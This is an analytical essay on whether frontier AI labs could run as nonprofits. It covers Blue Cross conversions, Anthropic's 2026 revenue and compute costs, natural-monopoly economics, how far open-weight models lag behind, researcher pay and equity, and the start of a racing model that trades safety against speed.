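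The Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans were older nonprofit insurers, each serving a state or region. Blue Cross of California sold about a fifth of a new subsidiary, WellPoint, to the public in 1993 and raised roughly $500 million. In 1994 the plans' national association dropped its rule against for-profit members, and several other plans later converted. The California plan became fully for-profit in 1996. Its charitable assets could not simply pass to shareholders, and two new foundations received more than $3 billion from the conversion.

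Managers who wanted to convert a nonprofit to for-profit status generally said they needed capital, but they could also expect shares and bonuses. In 2003 Maryland's insurance commissioner blocked CareFirst, a nonprofit Blue Cross plan, from converting and selling itself to WellPoint for $1.37 billion, partly because CareFirst had not shown it needed to convert. CareFirst remained a nonprofit and stayed in business, and in 2014 the District of Columbia's insurance commissioner ruled that one of its companies held too large a surplus. This case supports the governance explanation, because a regulator examined a claim of financial necessity and rejected it.

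Hospitals changed less. For-profit chains bought many nonprofit hospitals in the 1990s, but nonprofits still run more than half of US community hospitals. Nonprofit hospitals can issue bonds that pay interest free of federal tax, and they rarely need to double in size in a year.

A nonprofit can become very large this way. Kaiser Permanente's nonprofit health plan and hospitals took in about $100.8 billion in 2023, more than Anthropic's total revenue up to September 2026. Motorists' dues support the AAA, which has over 59 million members, according to *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*. But Kaiser's operating income that year was only about a third of one percent of its revenue. That margin can sustain a large organisation, but it is far too small for one whose costs more than double every year.

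### Products, revenue and compute

AI companies can grow faster than hospitals because each step in their growth helps pay for the next. A better model attracts customers, and the company spends their payments on compute to serve them and to train an even better model.

Anthropic's figures show how long this took to work. The annual revenue figures through 2025 are from *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter analysis of the company's prospectus, and the 2026 figure is from AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

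| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $433 million | $0.09 |
| 2024 | $386 million | $2.5 billion | $0.15 |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $6.8 billion | $0.68 |
| January–September 2026 | $33.2 billion | Nearly $19 billion | About $1.80 |

For three years, revenue from customers did not cover the cost of compute, let alone salaries. Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025 (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). Earlier press projections had implied a shortfall of about $5.2 billion.

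Anthropic's existing customers then began to spend much more. In September 2026, customers from a year earlier were together paying about nine times as much, a net revenue retention of about 900%, Rijo reports. The number of customers worth at least $100,000 a year rose from 950 to more than 11,900 over the same twelve months, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, its first in the six quarters that the first prospectus covered.

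Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss of $567 million included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without those charges it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the loss doesn't show that the loop had stopped. But revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to about $1.70, mostly because of expensive short-term compute, so a lab can't count on each dollar of compute bringing in more than the last. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, adds that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter.

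The company's net loss is a poor guide to how much money it needed. The loss was $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but AP attributes $94 billion of that to an accounting adjustment. Investors held notes convertible into shares, and the notes became more valuable as the company did. Accountants record that increase as a loss, although no cash leaves the company.

### Could a nonprofit have sold access instead?

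A nonprofit with the same customers would have needed less outside cash than these totals suggest. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Mowshowitz writes that the company "has spent very little money". Most of the money it raised, $110.8 billion, came in the first half of 2026, when its operations were already bringing in more cash than they used. Based on these figures, Anthropic had used about $13 billion of investors' money by the end of 2025. Tully puts its cash lower, at $122 billion, which would raise the estimate to about $23 billion.

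Even the higher figure is not far above what Americans gave in megagifts in one year. But donors would have had to give most of it to a single lab between 2023 and 2025, before anyone knew whether the lab would succeed. The estimate also leaves out Anthropic's share-based pay. Excluding that pay and some other charges improved the company's operating result by about $2.3 billion in the first half of 2026. A nonprofit would have had to replace some of that pay with cash or manage without some of the staff.

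Anthropic's unspent money is useful too, because it reassures suppliers. At the end of September 2026, the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice what it owed under its commitments for the following year. A nonprofit that only broke even might have kept running, but it would have struggled to match a competitor that had just raised $65 billion.

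US law would probably have allowed a nonprofit to sell access to its models, with restrictions. A tax-exempt charity may charge for services that further its charitable purpose, as hospitals and universities do. If it regularly runs a business that is not substantially related to that purpose, it pays corporate tax on the profits. Spending the profits on the mission doesn't make the business related, so a lab that sold a coding assistant to banks would have to show that the sales themselves served an educational or scientific purpose, not just that they paid for safety research.

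If unrelated business became a substantial purpose, the lab could lose its tax exemption altogether. In B.S.W. Group (1978), the US Tax Court denied an exemption to an organisation that planned to sell consulting services to other nonprofits at or near cost, because commercial firms carry on the same kind of business. Treasury rules also require exempt scientific research to serve the public interest. A lab would find this harder to show if it kept its best models secret to charge for them. It would have strengthened its case by giving researchers free access, publishing its results and charging charities less.

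The nonprofit could have survived losing its tax exemption, because the exemption comes from federal law and the nonprofit form from state law. Many Blue Cross plans remained nonprofits for years after Congress took away their exemption in 1986. A lab with heavy losses would have owed little or no income tax anyway, but its donors would have lost their deduction when it most needed their money.

A safer arrangement was for the nonprofit to own a taxable company that sold access and paid its after-tax profits to the nonprofit as dividends, which are generally tax-free for a charity. The nonprofit could then keep its tax exemption while the company operated like any other business. If the nonprofit kept full ownership, raising capital would still have been difficult. It could instead sell part of the company to investors, as OpenAI did in 2019, but then it would have to protect its mission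 from them. Eldar and Orberg (2026) consider stronger safeguards for this purpose, and some foundation-controlled companies have kept outside shareholders for decades.

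## Why are there so few frontier labs?

A frontier lab has to pay for research and training before it can serve anyone, and that cost is the same however many customers it gets. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), an economic analysis of the industry, argues that this favours a small number of large firms. It divides a lab's costs into the large fixed cost of training a model, a smaller fixed cost of adapting it to each kind of use, and a low variable cost of answering each request.

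### Fixed costs and the size of the market

average cost per unit = (fixed cost ÷ units sold) + variable cost per unit

Suppose a lab spends $5 billion to develop a model and $1 to serve each unit of use. If it sells 10 billion units, the fixed cost adds 50 cents to each, and the average cost is $1.50. A rival with the same costs and an equally good model that sells only 1 billion units has an average cost of $6. At a price of $2, the larger lab makes $5 billion and the smaller one loses $4 billion.

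The two labs together spend $21 billion to supply 11 billion units, while one lab could supply them all for $16 billion. Economists call an industry a natural monopoly if one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Narechania (2022), in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, suggested that some uses of machine learning might be natural monopolies, like railways, electric grids and telephone networks.

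Korinek and Vipra add that labs benefit from economies of scope, because one model can check code, edit text and plan a holiday. A rival that offers only one of these services may have to recover a similar training cost from far fewer customers.

The size of the market determines how much it matters that several labs duplicate the fixed cost. The table extends the example to four labs of equal size.

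| Total units sold | Fixed cost per lab | Average cost with one lab | Average cost with four labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | $5 billion | $1.50 | $3.00 |
| 100 billion | $5 billion | $1.05 | $1.20 |
| 100 billion | $50 billion | $1.50 | $3.00 |

If the market grows tenfold and the fixed cost stays the same, the average cost with four labs is only about 14% higher than with one. If the fixed cost also grows tenfold, the average cost with four labs is again twice as high. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether costs or expected profits would grow faster. Anthropic's revenue has since grown much faster than its spending on compute, but some of that revenue may have been taken from rivals, so its growth is an imperfect guide to growth in the whole market.

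Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, argue that fixed costs are already small relative to the market. They compare a speculative $1 billion for training GPT-5 with roughly $5 billion for serving ChatGPT's users and more than $13 billion in expected revenue for OpenAI in 2025. But the $1 billion covers only one training run, and a lab also has to pay for experiments and its next model. Anthropic reportedly spent more of its 2025 compute budget on research and training than on serving users.

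### Price wars and tipping

When customers see two models as interchangeable, each lab can win the other's customers by charging slightly less. In the simplest theory, known as Bertrand competition, the labs keep undercutting each other until the price equals the variable cost. Both labs in the example would then charge $1, and neither would recover any of its $5 billion.

Korinek and Vipra thought the industry was close to this in late 2024. The leading models were so similar that, in comparisons judged by users, OpenAI's top-ranked model would have beaten Anthropic's fourth-ranked one only about 58% of the time. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in under 20 months.

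Anthropic's reported gross margin of 40% in 2025 suggests that competition was less severe by then, since its prices were well above the cost of serving customers. Goldstein and Salib point out that the labs' products differ. One model may be better at writing code and another at mathematics, and some customers may be willing to pay for both.

Korinek and Vipra's larger worry is that the market will "tip", as the markets for many digital platforms did. Many companies enter such a market and lose money for years, until most give up and the one or few that remain can raise their prices. Economies of scale and users' habits contribute to this. Network effects, which make a product more useful as more people join, matter less for AI than for social media, because a ChatGPT user gains little when a stranger signs up.

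It is less clear whether a lab with more users gets a better model from their data. Goldstein and Salib call user data "to a first approximation, irrelevant". Labs now make much of their progress through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This depends more on well-designed problems than on users. But Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), a newsletter article, suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by applying reinforcement learning directly to user feedback. The labs with the most users would then have an advantage that outsiders could not easily copy.

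AI could also tip the market in a way older platforms could not. A lab can use its best internal model to speed up research on the next one. Korinek and Vipra think this could move the leader further and further ahead if progress does not become harder too quickly.

So far the market has not tipped towards monopoly. Vipra and Korinek wrote *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) when OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of its competitors. They saw a strong tendency towards natural monopoly and suggested that regulators might have to treat leading labs like public utilities. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that outperformed the original GPT-4, and xAI had entered the top three within 17 months of its founding. Vipra and Korinek still worried about concentration, but now described the competition as fierce.

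Even so, catching up with GPT-4 was much easier than taking the lead. Goldstein and Salib name only four companies that could plausibly have claimed to have the world's best model in recent years: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The evidence counts against a monopoly but is compatible with an oligopoly, in which a few firms share the market.

### How closely others follow

Comparing open-weight models with closed ones is one way to measure how quickly other developers catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) dates when a publicly available closed model first matched the score of each major open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

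These delays are not unusual. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in early 2025. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. But followers may do better on familiar tests than on new work. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Leading labs may also have better models they have not released.

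Followers sometimes come very close to the frontier. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon on one widely used index. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, and it cost twice as much to use. By December another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, was clearly ahead on the index that Raschka used. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* had forecast that open models would reach the frontier on 3 December, the day Raschka measured the 93-day gap.

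A lead also loses its commercial value quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell fastest when a level of performance was new, by 66% a quarter, and about half as fast two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company may be able to charge extra for a new ability only briefly before competition and better technology lower its price. A lab that stopped developing new models would soon have little to sell at a good margin, so labs have to keep paying the fixed cost of developing them.

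Falling costs also benefit the leading labs. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for 0.04 cents. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, concludes that open models threaten the leading labs less than they seem to, because customers can often buy last year's performance cheaply from a leading lab.

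### Why copying is cheap and leading is not

Goldstein and Salib argue that matching the best model six months late is cheap. Part of the saving comes from better training methods, which, according to an estimate they cite, halve the cost of reaching a given capability about every eight months. At that rate, a six-month delay saves about 40%, which helps but still leaves a frontier model expensive.

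Their main example is DeepSeek V3, which outperformed GPT-4 after a training run that cost just over $5 million. OpenAI put GPT-4's training cost at more than $100 million, although Cottier and colleagues' amortised estimate is $40 million. DeepSeek V3 appeared 21 months after GPT-4, and the $5 million excludes the research that made the run so cheap.

A follower can save much more by accepting a slightly worse model. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute removes 20% of the error that training can remove. A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would then have 25% more of that error, and many customers would accept this for a much lower price.

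Followers can also train on a leader's outputs, a technique called distillation. The follower sends the leader's model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The follower then needs fewer people to write examples and fewer experiments to learn what good training data looks like. Vipra and Korinek mention Alpaca, an early open model trained on a closed model's outputs. Companies and governments disagree about how much today's Chinese labs rely on distillation.

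A follower cannot easily overtake the leader through distillation, because the leader's model has to exist first and its answers contain few solutions to problems that the model cannot solve. While the follower is copying that model, the leader is already working on the next one. To overtake the leader, the follower has to run its own experiments and large training runs, which brings its costs close to the leader's. Some labs can afford that, as xAI's rise showed, but they lose the cost advantage of imitation.

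Followers often lack the compute to take this step, and US export rules make chips harder for those in China to get. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it introduced Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it could not meet demand. Moonshot could let other companies run the model on their own machines by releasing the weights. That spreads the model widely but gives up some of the revenue that could pay for a larger training run. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the four highest-scoring models on 1 September 2026 were closed and the next four were open.

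### Ties to cloud and chip companies

Labs buy their compute from industries even more concentrated than their own. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors in early 2024. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) says that Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate cloud computing. All three have invested in leading labs, and Google also designs chips and trains frontier models.

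A supplier that is also a competitor could withhold compute or offer it on worse terms. Korinek and Vipra saw this risk for OpenAI, which in 2024 had to use Microsoft's cloud while Microsoft was developing its own models. OpenAI also asked investors that year not to fund its rivals.

Large companies have also absorbed smaller labs without formally buying them. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and agreed to a $650 million licensing deal with what remained of the company. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, as did Google DeepMind with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think rising investment requirements were an important factor in these deals.

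But investment from large technology companies also helped create competition at the frontier. Goldstein and Salib note that Google looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017, when it had the money, the computers and the newly invented transformer, on which today's language models are based. OpenAI and Anthropic could challenge Google partly because other large companies paid for their compute. Google itself also invested in Anthropic.

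The ties have become less exclusive since Korinek and Vipra wrote. Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their agreement in April 2026, according to a timeline from Kube-Dojo. Amazon, one of Anthropic's main backers, invested in OpenAI's $110 billion funding round in February 2026.

### Large scale under other owners

Economies of scale can explain why there are few frontier labs, but not why those labs are commercial, because the average-cost formula does not depend on who owns the lab. A nonprofit and a company would both have an average cost of $1.50 if they sold 10 billion units, and $6 if they sold 1 billion.

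Utilities have a cost structure similar to that of frontier labs, and they have many kinds of owner. An electric grid is expensive to build, but supplying one more house costs little. Investor-owned companies supply electricity to most Americans, while a city department supplies Los Angeles and customer-owned cooperatives supply much of the countryside. For much of the twentieth century, many European governments owned their countries' railways and telephone networks.

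Narechania and Sitaraman accept that AI tends towards concentration but include public options and cooperative governance among their remedies. Goldstein and Salib doubt that a state-run or state-funded lab would do especially well, because private companies already spend heavily and compete hard for skilled staff. They may be right, but their argument concerns money and talent rather than economies of scale.

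Utilities are also much safer to finance than frontier labs, because a lab's customers can switch to a rival more easily than a grid's customers can. The risk of losing customers deters lenders and donors more than shareholders. Governments can also take that risk, because they can pay for a lab out of taxes, as the US Department of Energy did for its supercomputers.

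## Could a nonprofit hire and keep the researchers?

OpenAI hired many leading AI researchers while it was still a nonprofit. Its tax return for 2018 lists Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, among its best-paid employees. But OpenAI could pay them only in cash. Leading labs now pay largely in shares, which a nonprofit does not have.

### OpenAI's salaries before 2019

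US charities have to disclose what they pay their leaders and best-paid employees. The figures below show cash pay and come from ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a collection of OpenAI's tax returns. A dash means the return does not list the person.

| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | $1,900,000 | $748,908 | $175,000 |
| Ian Goodfellow | $808,243 | – | – |
| Pieter Abbeel | $425,000 | $658,077 | – |
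| John Schulman | $275,000 | $718,728 | $541,667 |
| Greg Brockman | $175,000 | $264,201 | $175,000 |
| Diederik Kingma | $172,917 | $545,833 | $385,128 |
| Jakub Pachocki | – | – | $416,667 |
| Dario Amodei | – | – | $384,167 |

Much of the 2016 pay was signing bonuses. Sutskever, a co-founder who led OpenAI's research, received a $900,000 salary and a $1 million bonus, according to tax data on Siviq. Goodfellow, who joined from Google that March, received $208,243 and a $600,000 bonus. By 2018, Sutskever and Brockman, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, each received $175,000, about a third of Schulman's pay.

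Companies were offering the best-known researchers more. Metz (2018), in *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*, reported that AI specialists with little or no industry experience could make $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock, and that top names could make millions. Sutskever told Metz that he had turned down offers worth several times what he accepted at OpenAI, and that others had done the same. He had a reason to make OpenAI sound attractive to idealists, but the market rates make his account plausible.

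OpenAI could also afford its staff. Its spending on salaries fell from about $15 million in 2017, half of its expenses, to about $13 million in 2018, a quarter of its expenses. Its total expenses grew by 80% between the two years, so salaries weren't the cause of that growth.

OpenAI found it harder to keep researchers than to hire them. Metz reports that Goodfellow went back to Google after 11 months, Abbeel and two colleagues left to start a robotics company, and Andrej Karpathy became head of AI at Tesla. In an email of 31 January 2018, published by OpenAI (2024), Brockman wrote, "We lose people on comp currently, but pretty much only on comp." He was writing to Elon Musk, then a major donor, so he had a reason to present departures as a problem that money could solve. Pay only partly explains the departures Metz lists, since founding a company or running AI at Tesla can bring shares but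 also brings more control over the work.

In an email, Brockman said he wanted OpenAI to grow from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020. OpenAI might persuade a few dozen idealists to accept less than Google would pay, but a staff of 900 would probably include many who cared less about its mission. In the same email, he called the "moral high ground" OpenAI's biggest tool and wrote that keeping it meant trying to remain a nonprofit.

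### What a mission is worth in wages

Two economists, Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak, modelled the effect Brockman was counting on in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005). In their model, an employer can see whether a project succeeds but not how hard the employee works, so the employer pays a bonus for success. An employee who cares about the mission also values success for its own sake, and the model puts a sum of money on that. If the employee has no better offer elsewhere, the employer does best with this bonus:

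bonus = (value of success to the employer − value of success to the employee) ÷ 2

The employer pays no bonus if the result is negative. Suppose success is worth $10 million to a lab. The lab would promise a $5 million bonus to a researcher who cares only about money, but $3 million to one who values success itself at $4 million. The second researcher also works harder, because success is worth $7 million to them, including the bonus, rather than $5 million. In the model, this makes success 40% more likely. The lab pays bonuses more often with the second researcher, but its expected spending on them is 16% lower.

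This saving, as a share of salary, depends on what other employers offer. A researcher might give up $500,000 a year to work for a mission she believes in. If a rival offers her $1 million, a nonprofit can hire her for $500,000, a 50% discount. If the rival offers $10 million, the nonprofit has to pay $9.5 million, a 5% discount. The mission may be worth more to researchers now than in 2016, because many of them expect powerful AI soon and care who builds it. But it would have to be worth ten times as much, or $5 million a year, to keep the discount at 50%.

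There is good evidence from biology that researchers accept lower pay in return for more freedom in their research. For *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern collected job offers made to biologists with doctorates. Employers who let scientists publish and follow their own research interests offered about 25% less. Stern compared offers made to the same person because the most able scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom, which hides the trade-off in comparisons between different people.

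Part of OpenAI's early appeal to researchers was its promise to share much of its work. By January 2018, however, it did not encourage its staff to write papers, according to Brockman's email. Commercial labs now keep much of their best research secret, so a nonprofit that published everything could still offer researchers something those labs do not. But a love of science can also draw people to the richest labs, because the most interesting experiments need the most chips. In July 2017 OpenAI had 600 graphics processors, while Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI teams, had about 100,000.

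A nonprofit can use its mission to hire people for lower pay only if they believe the mission will last. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a court to let them file a brief opposing OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control of the company. They wrote that OpenAI had used its nonprofit structure to recruit people and had repeatedly assured staff that nonprofit control was critical to the mission. If they were right, the structure helped OpenAI hire, and OpenAI would lose some of that advantage by abandoning it.

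### Why equity matters more than salary

Suppose a nonprofit pays one researcher a $1 million cash bonus, while a company gives another researcher shares worth $1 million. If the company's valuation then rises twentyfold and new share issues reduce the researcher's percentage by a third, the shares are worth about $13 million. The company doesn't have to fund the $12 million gain, because it comes from investors willing to pay more for the shares. A nonprofit can match the first $1 million, but to match the gain it would have to promise a large cash payment it might be unable to make.

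The pay of Anthropic's leaders shows the size of this effect. For 2025, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, each received $654,167 in salary, plus stock and options that Anthropic valued at about $13 million combined. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, calculated that the stock and options would be worth about $330 million at a company valuation of $2 trillion. Anthropic went public at $1.5 trillion, which would make them worth roughly $250 million, or 19 times Anthropic's original valuation of them.

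Ordinary engineers have gained too. Some who joined Anthropic in 2023 now hold shares worth tens of millions of dollars, according to figures from the pay-tracking site Levels.fyi reported by the Taiwanese outlet Sun Media (2026). Some stock awards that OpenAI made in 2022 and 2023 may be worth more than $50 million. These are estimates of paper wealth before tax. Employees usually have to stay four or five years to receive all their shares, so they have a strong reason to stay while the price is rising.

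Employees can sometimes sell their shares before a company goes public. In *AI liquidity*, Wilson (2026) put the amount that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out at $14 billion, although part of that may have gone to investors who sold at the same time.

Even the salaries are now large. OpenAI's British subsidiary had an average of 110 employees in 2025 and spent about £87.3 million on wages and £168 million on stock awards, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (2026), which cited the subsidiary's accounts. That is about £794,000 in wages and £1.53 million in stock per person. The total, about £2.32 million per person, is more than double the previous year's figure.

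Hale (2026) reported in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* that Anthropic's staff cost it more than $100,000 per person per month. That figure almost certainly includes equity, since even Dario Amodei's salary is about $117,000 a month ($1.4 million a year) after a raise in July 2026.

Cottier and colleagues estimate that research staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing leading models up to 2023, or 19–33% if equity is excluded. They assumed a base salary of $140,000 to $160,000 and annual equity of $35,000 to $490,000. Their ranges imply that equity made up at most about a quarter of total development costs. For GPT-4, a nonprofit would have needed at most about $45 million in cash to replace the equity. A lab with $1 billion could have afforded that, but the researchers would have missed the later rise in OpenAI's valuation.

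Even at 2025 rates, pay is a smaller obstacle than compute. At the British subsidiary's average, including stock, GPT-4's 284 contributors would cost about £660 million a year. Employing ten times as many people for a year would cost slightly less than Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. An organisation that could pay for frontier compute could therefore probably pay researchers the market rate in cash, but it would have more trouble hiring those who wanted the chance of a fortune.

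US law makes the cash alternative somewhat more expensive. Charities cannot pay more than is reasonable, though they can justify their pay by citing what companies pay for similar work. They also owe a 21% tax on pay above $1 million, which comes to about $1.9 million on a $10 million package. Congress applied the tax to each charity's five best-paid employees from 2018 and extended it to all employees from 2026.

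OpenAI's founders discussed another way to give researchers equity before they announced the lab. The proposal combined a salary from the nonprofit with stock in Y Combinator, a start-up investor then run by Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive. Musk objected in November 2015 that this "muddies the alignment of incentives" and suggested an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit. Researchers who hold stock in an outside company have no financial reason to want the charity itself to become commercial. But a donor has to give up that stock, and the lab's own success won't raise its value.

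From 2019 OpenAI could offer staff a stake in its new for-profit arm, but cash pay did not jump. Schulman received about $467,000 from the nonprofit and related entities in 2019, less than in 2018, and Sutskever received about $300,000 a year from 2020 to 2023. If OpenAI had created the for-profit arm mainly to pay higher salaries, one would expect these figures to rise. They are more consistent with equity being the main attraction.

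### Meta's offers and the researchers who stayed

In mid-2025 Meta began recruiting for a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, reportedly offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million. The Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) compared the accounts of those involved. Altman and Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, both confirmed that Meta was making offers, and Mann called them cheap compared with the value such researchers create. A Meta spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay. The $100 million is therefore best treated as a disputed description of some offers, not as anyone's salary.

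Higher pay did persuade some researchers to change jobs. Of the first eleven recruits Meta named in June 2025, seven came from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, who had worked at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI before co-founding a start-up, turned down an offer from Meta of about $125 million in stock and cash over four years. He accepted when Meta roughly doubled it.

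Paying so much can make sense for a company with large computing bills. Huxiu describes the pay as a premium for whoever can relieve the current bottleneck. A researcher who finds a training method that saves 1% of a $10 billion compute budget would save the company $100 million. The researcher is also worth more to a lab if a rival would otherwise benefit from their work. A nonprofit with a small compute budget gains less from the same discovery, so it has less reason to match the offer even if it has the cash.

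The best comparison of retention predates Meta's campaign. The venture capital firm SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* for 2025 found that Anthropic kept 80% of its employees through their second year, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were also eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. This is consistent with a mission helping to keep people, because Anthropic emphasizes safety more than Meta does and lost fewer staff to richer companies.

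But Anthropic was also hiring quickly, so more people would probably move to it than leave it for the other lab even if the two were equally attractive. Google DeepMind, part of a conventional company, kept nearly as many people as Anthropic.

More recent figures are harder to interpret. Huxiu cites data from People in AI, which tracks researchers' careers, showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. At Anthropic, the number of researchers rose by about 150%, and their median tenure was only 0.8 years. Growth that fast would put the median below one year even if nobody left, because at least 60% of the researchers must have joined during that year.

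Anthropic's staff also had a financial reason to stay. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at $1.5 trillion when it went public. A researcher who kept shares worth $5 million at the earlier valuation would have had about $120 million at the later one, before dilution. Nobody could be sure of that in 2025, but many employees surely hoped for a large gain. Refusing Meta's money was therefore a much smaller sacrifice than it would have been at a nonprofit.

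At current pay levels, a mission can probably decide which of several well-paying labs a researcher joins, but most people with offers from those labs would give up only a small part of their pay for it. Some researchers would still accept far less. They may include people who are already rich from an earlier job and care little about another $10 million, and people who believe that AGI is close and that a particular lab will handle it better. A nonprofit could build a strong small team from them, but none has tested whether it could hire, without offering shares, the hundreds of researchers and engineers a frontier lab now needs.

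### Staff shares and control by a nonprofit

Equity also changes what employees want from a board. If the board delayed a model and the company's value fell by 30% as a result, an employee with $10 million in shares would lose $3 million. Staff with fixed salaries might also dislike the delay, but it wouldn't reduce their savings.

OpenAI co-founders Brockman and Sutskever described this effect in themselves before anyone held a share. In September 2017, while negotiating with Musk over a for-profit company that he would initially control, they wrote to him and Altman that they had let the prospect of financial returns in two or three years drive their decisions. They said they had not objected to Musk's terms earlier because "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" The admission reflected badly on them, which makes the email more credible than most of the correspondence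 in the dispute.

Six years later, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave after the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman. Many were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman was back within four days, after heavy pressure from investors and what Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, calls an "unprecedented employee revolt". The share sale gave staff a financial reason to want him back, but loyalty to Altman and anger at how the board had acted could have caused the revolt without it. Researchers who are hard to replace also have power over an employer whether or not they own shares, as Glaeser's evidence on hospitals and universities suggests.

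Equity can also keep individual critics quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take back equity that departing employees had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign, although he expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI then dropped the threat and said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

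Kokotajlo and the twelve former employees who defended nonprofit control show that some people will act, or at least risk acting, against their financial interest. Current employees also challenge their managers. Curi (October 2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that elite researchers were leading a rebellion at the frontier companies. Staff equity is best seen as a steady pressure towards growth that strong convictions can sometimes overcome.

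Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides for a special class of stock that gives employees other than the co-founders votes on certain limited matters. These shares carry no right to profits, although employees can also own ordinary shares. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The employees' votes could protect the mission against poor trustees, but they could also let people with large shareholdings override trustees who wanted to put safety ahead of the share price. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which would reduce their personal gain from growth, but the pledges are not legally binding.

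## Do national-security interests favour commercial labs?

Governments can affect which labs lead, because they buy AI systems, control exports and can bar a supplier from public contracts. The argument that this favours commercial labs has four steps:

1. Governments expect the country with the best AI to gain a military and economic advantage, so they want their own country to lead.
2. They buy from whichever labs have the best models, which gives those labs revenue, security clearances and political support.
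3. They fear a rival country's lead more than they value restraint, so they hesitate to slow their own labs down.
4. They penalise a lab that refuses certain uses, and give its work to a more willing competitor.

If all this is right, a lab that grows fast and accepts its customers' terms will do better than one that slows down or turns down work for its mission. A nonprofit would suffer most if its charitable purpose made it more likely to refuse work.

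### A model of racing

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled how fear of a rival affects safety. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and the first to succeed takes everything. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is its skill minus its safety level, and the fastest team wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

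A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its "enmity", a number between 0 and 1. At an enmity of 1, the team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

If every team knows how skilled the others are, the leading team ends up with this level of safety, up to a maximum of 1:

safety = lead in skill ÷ enmity

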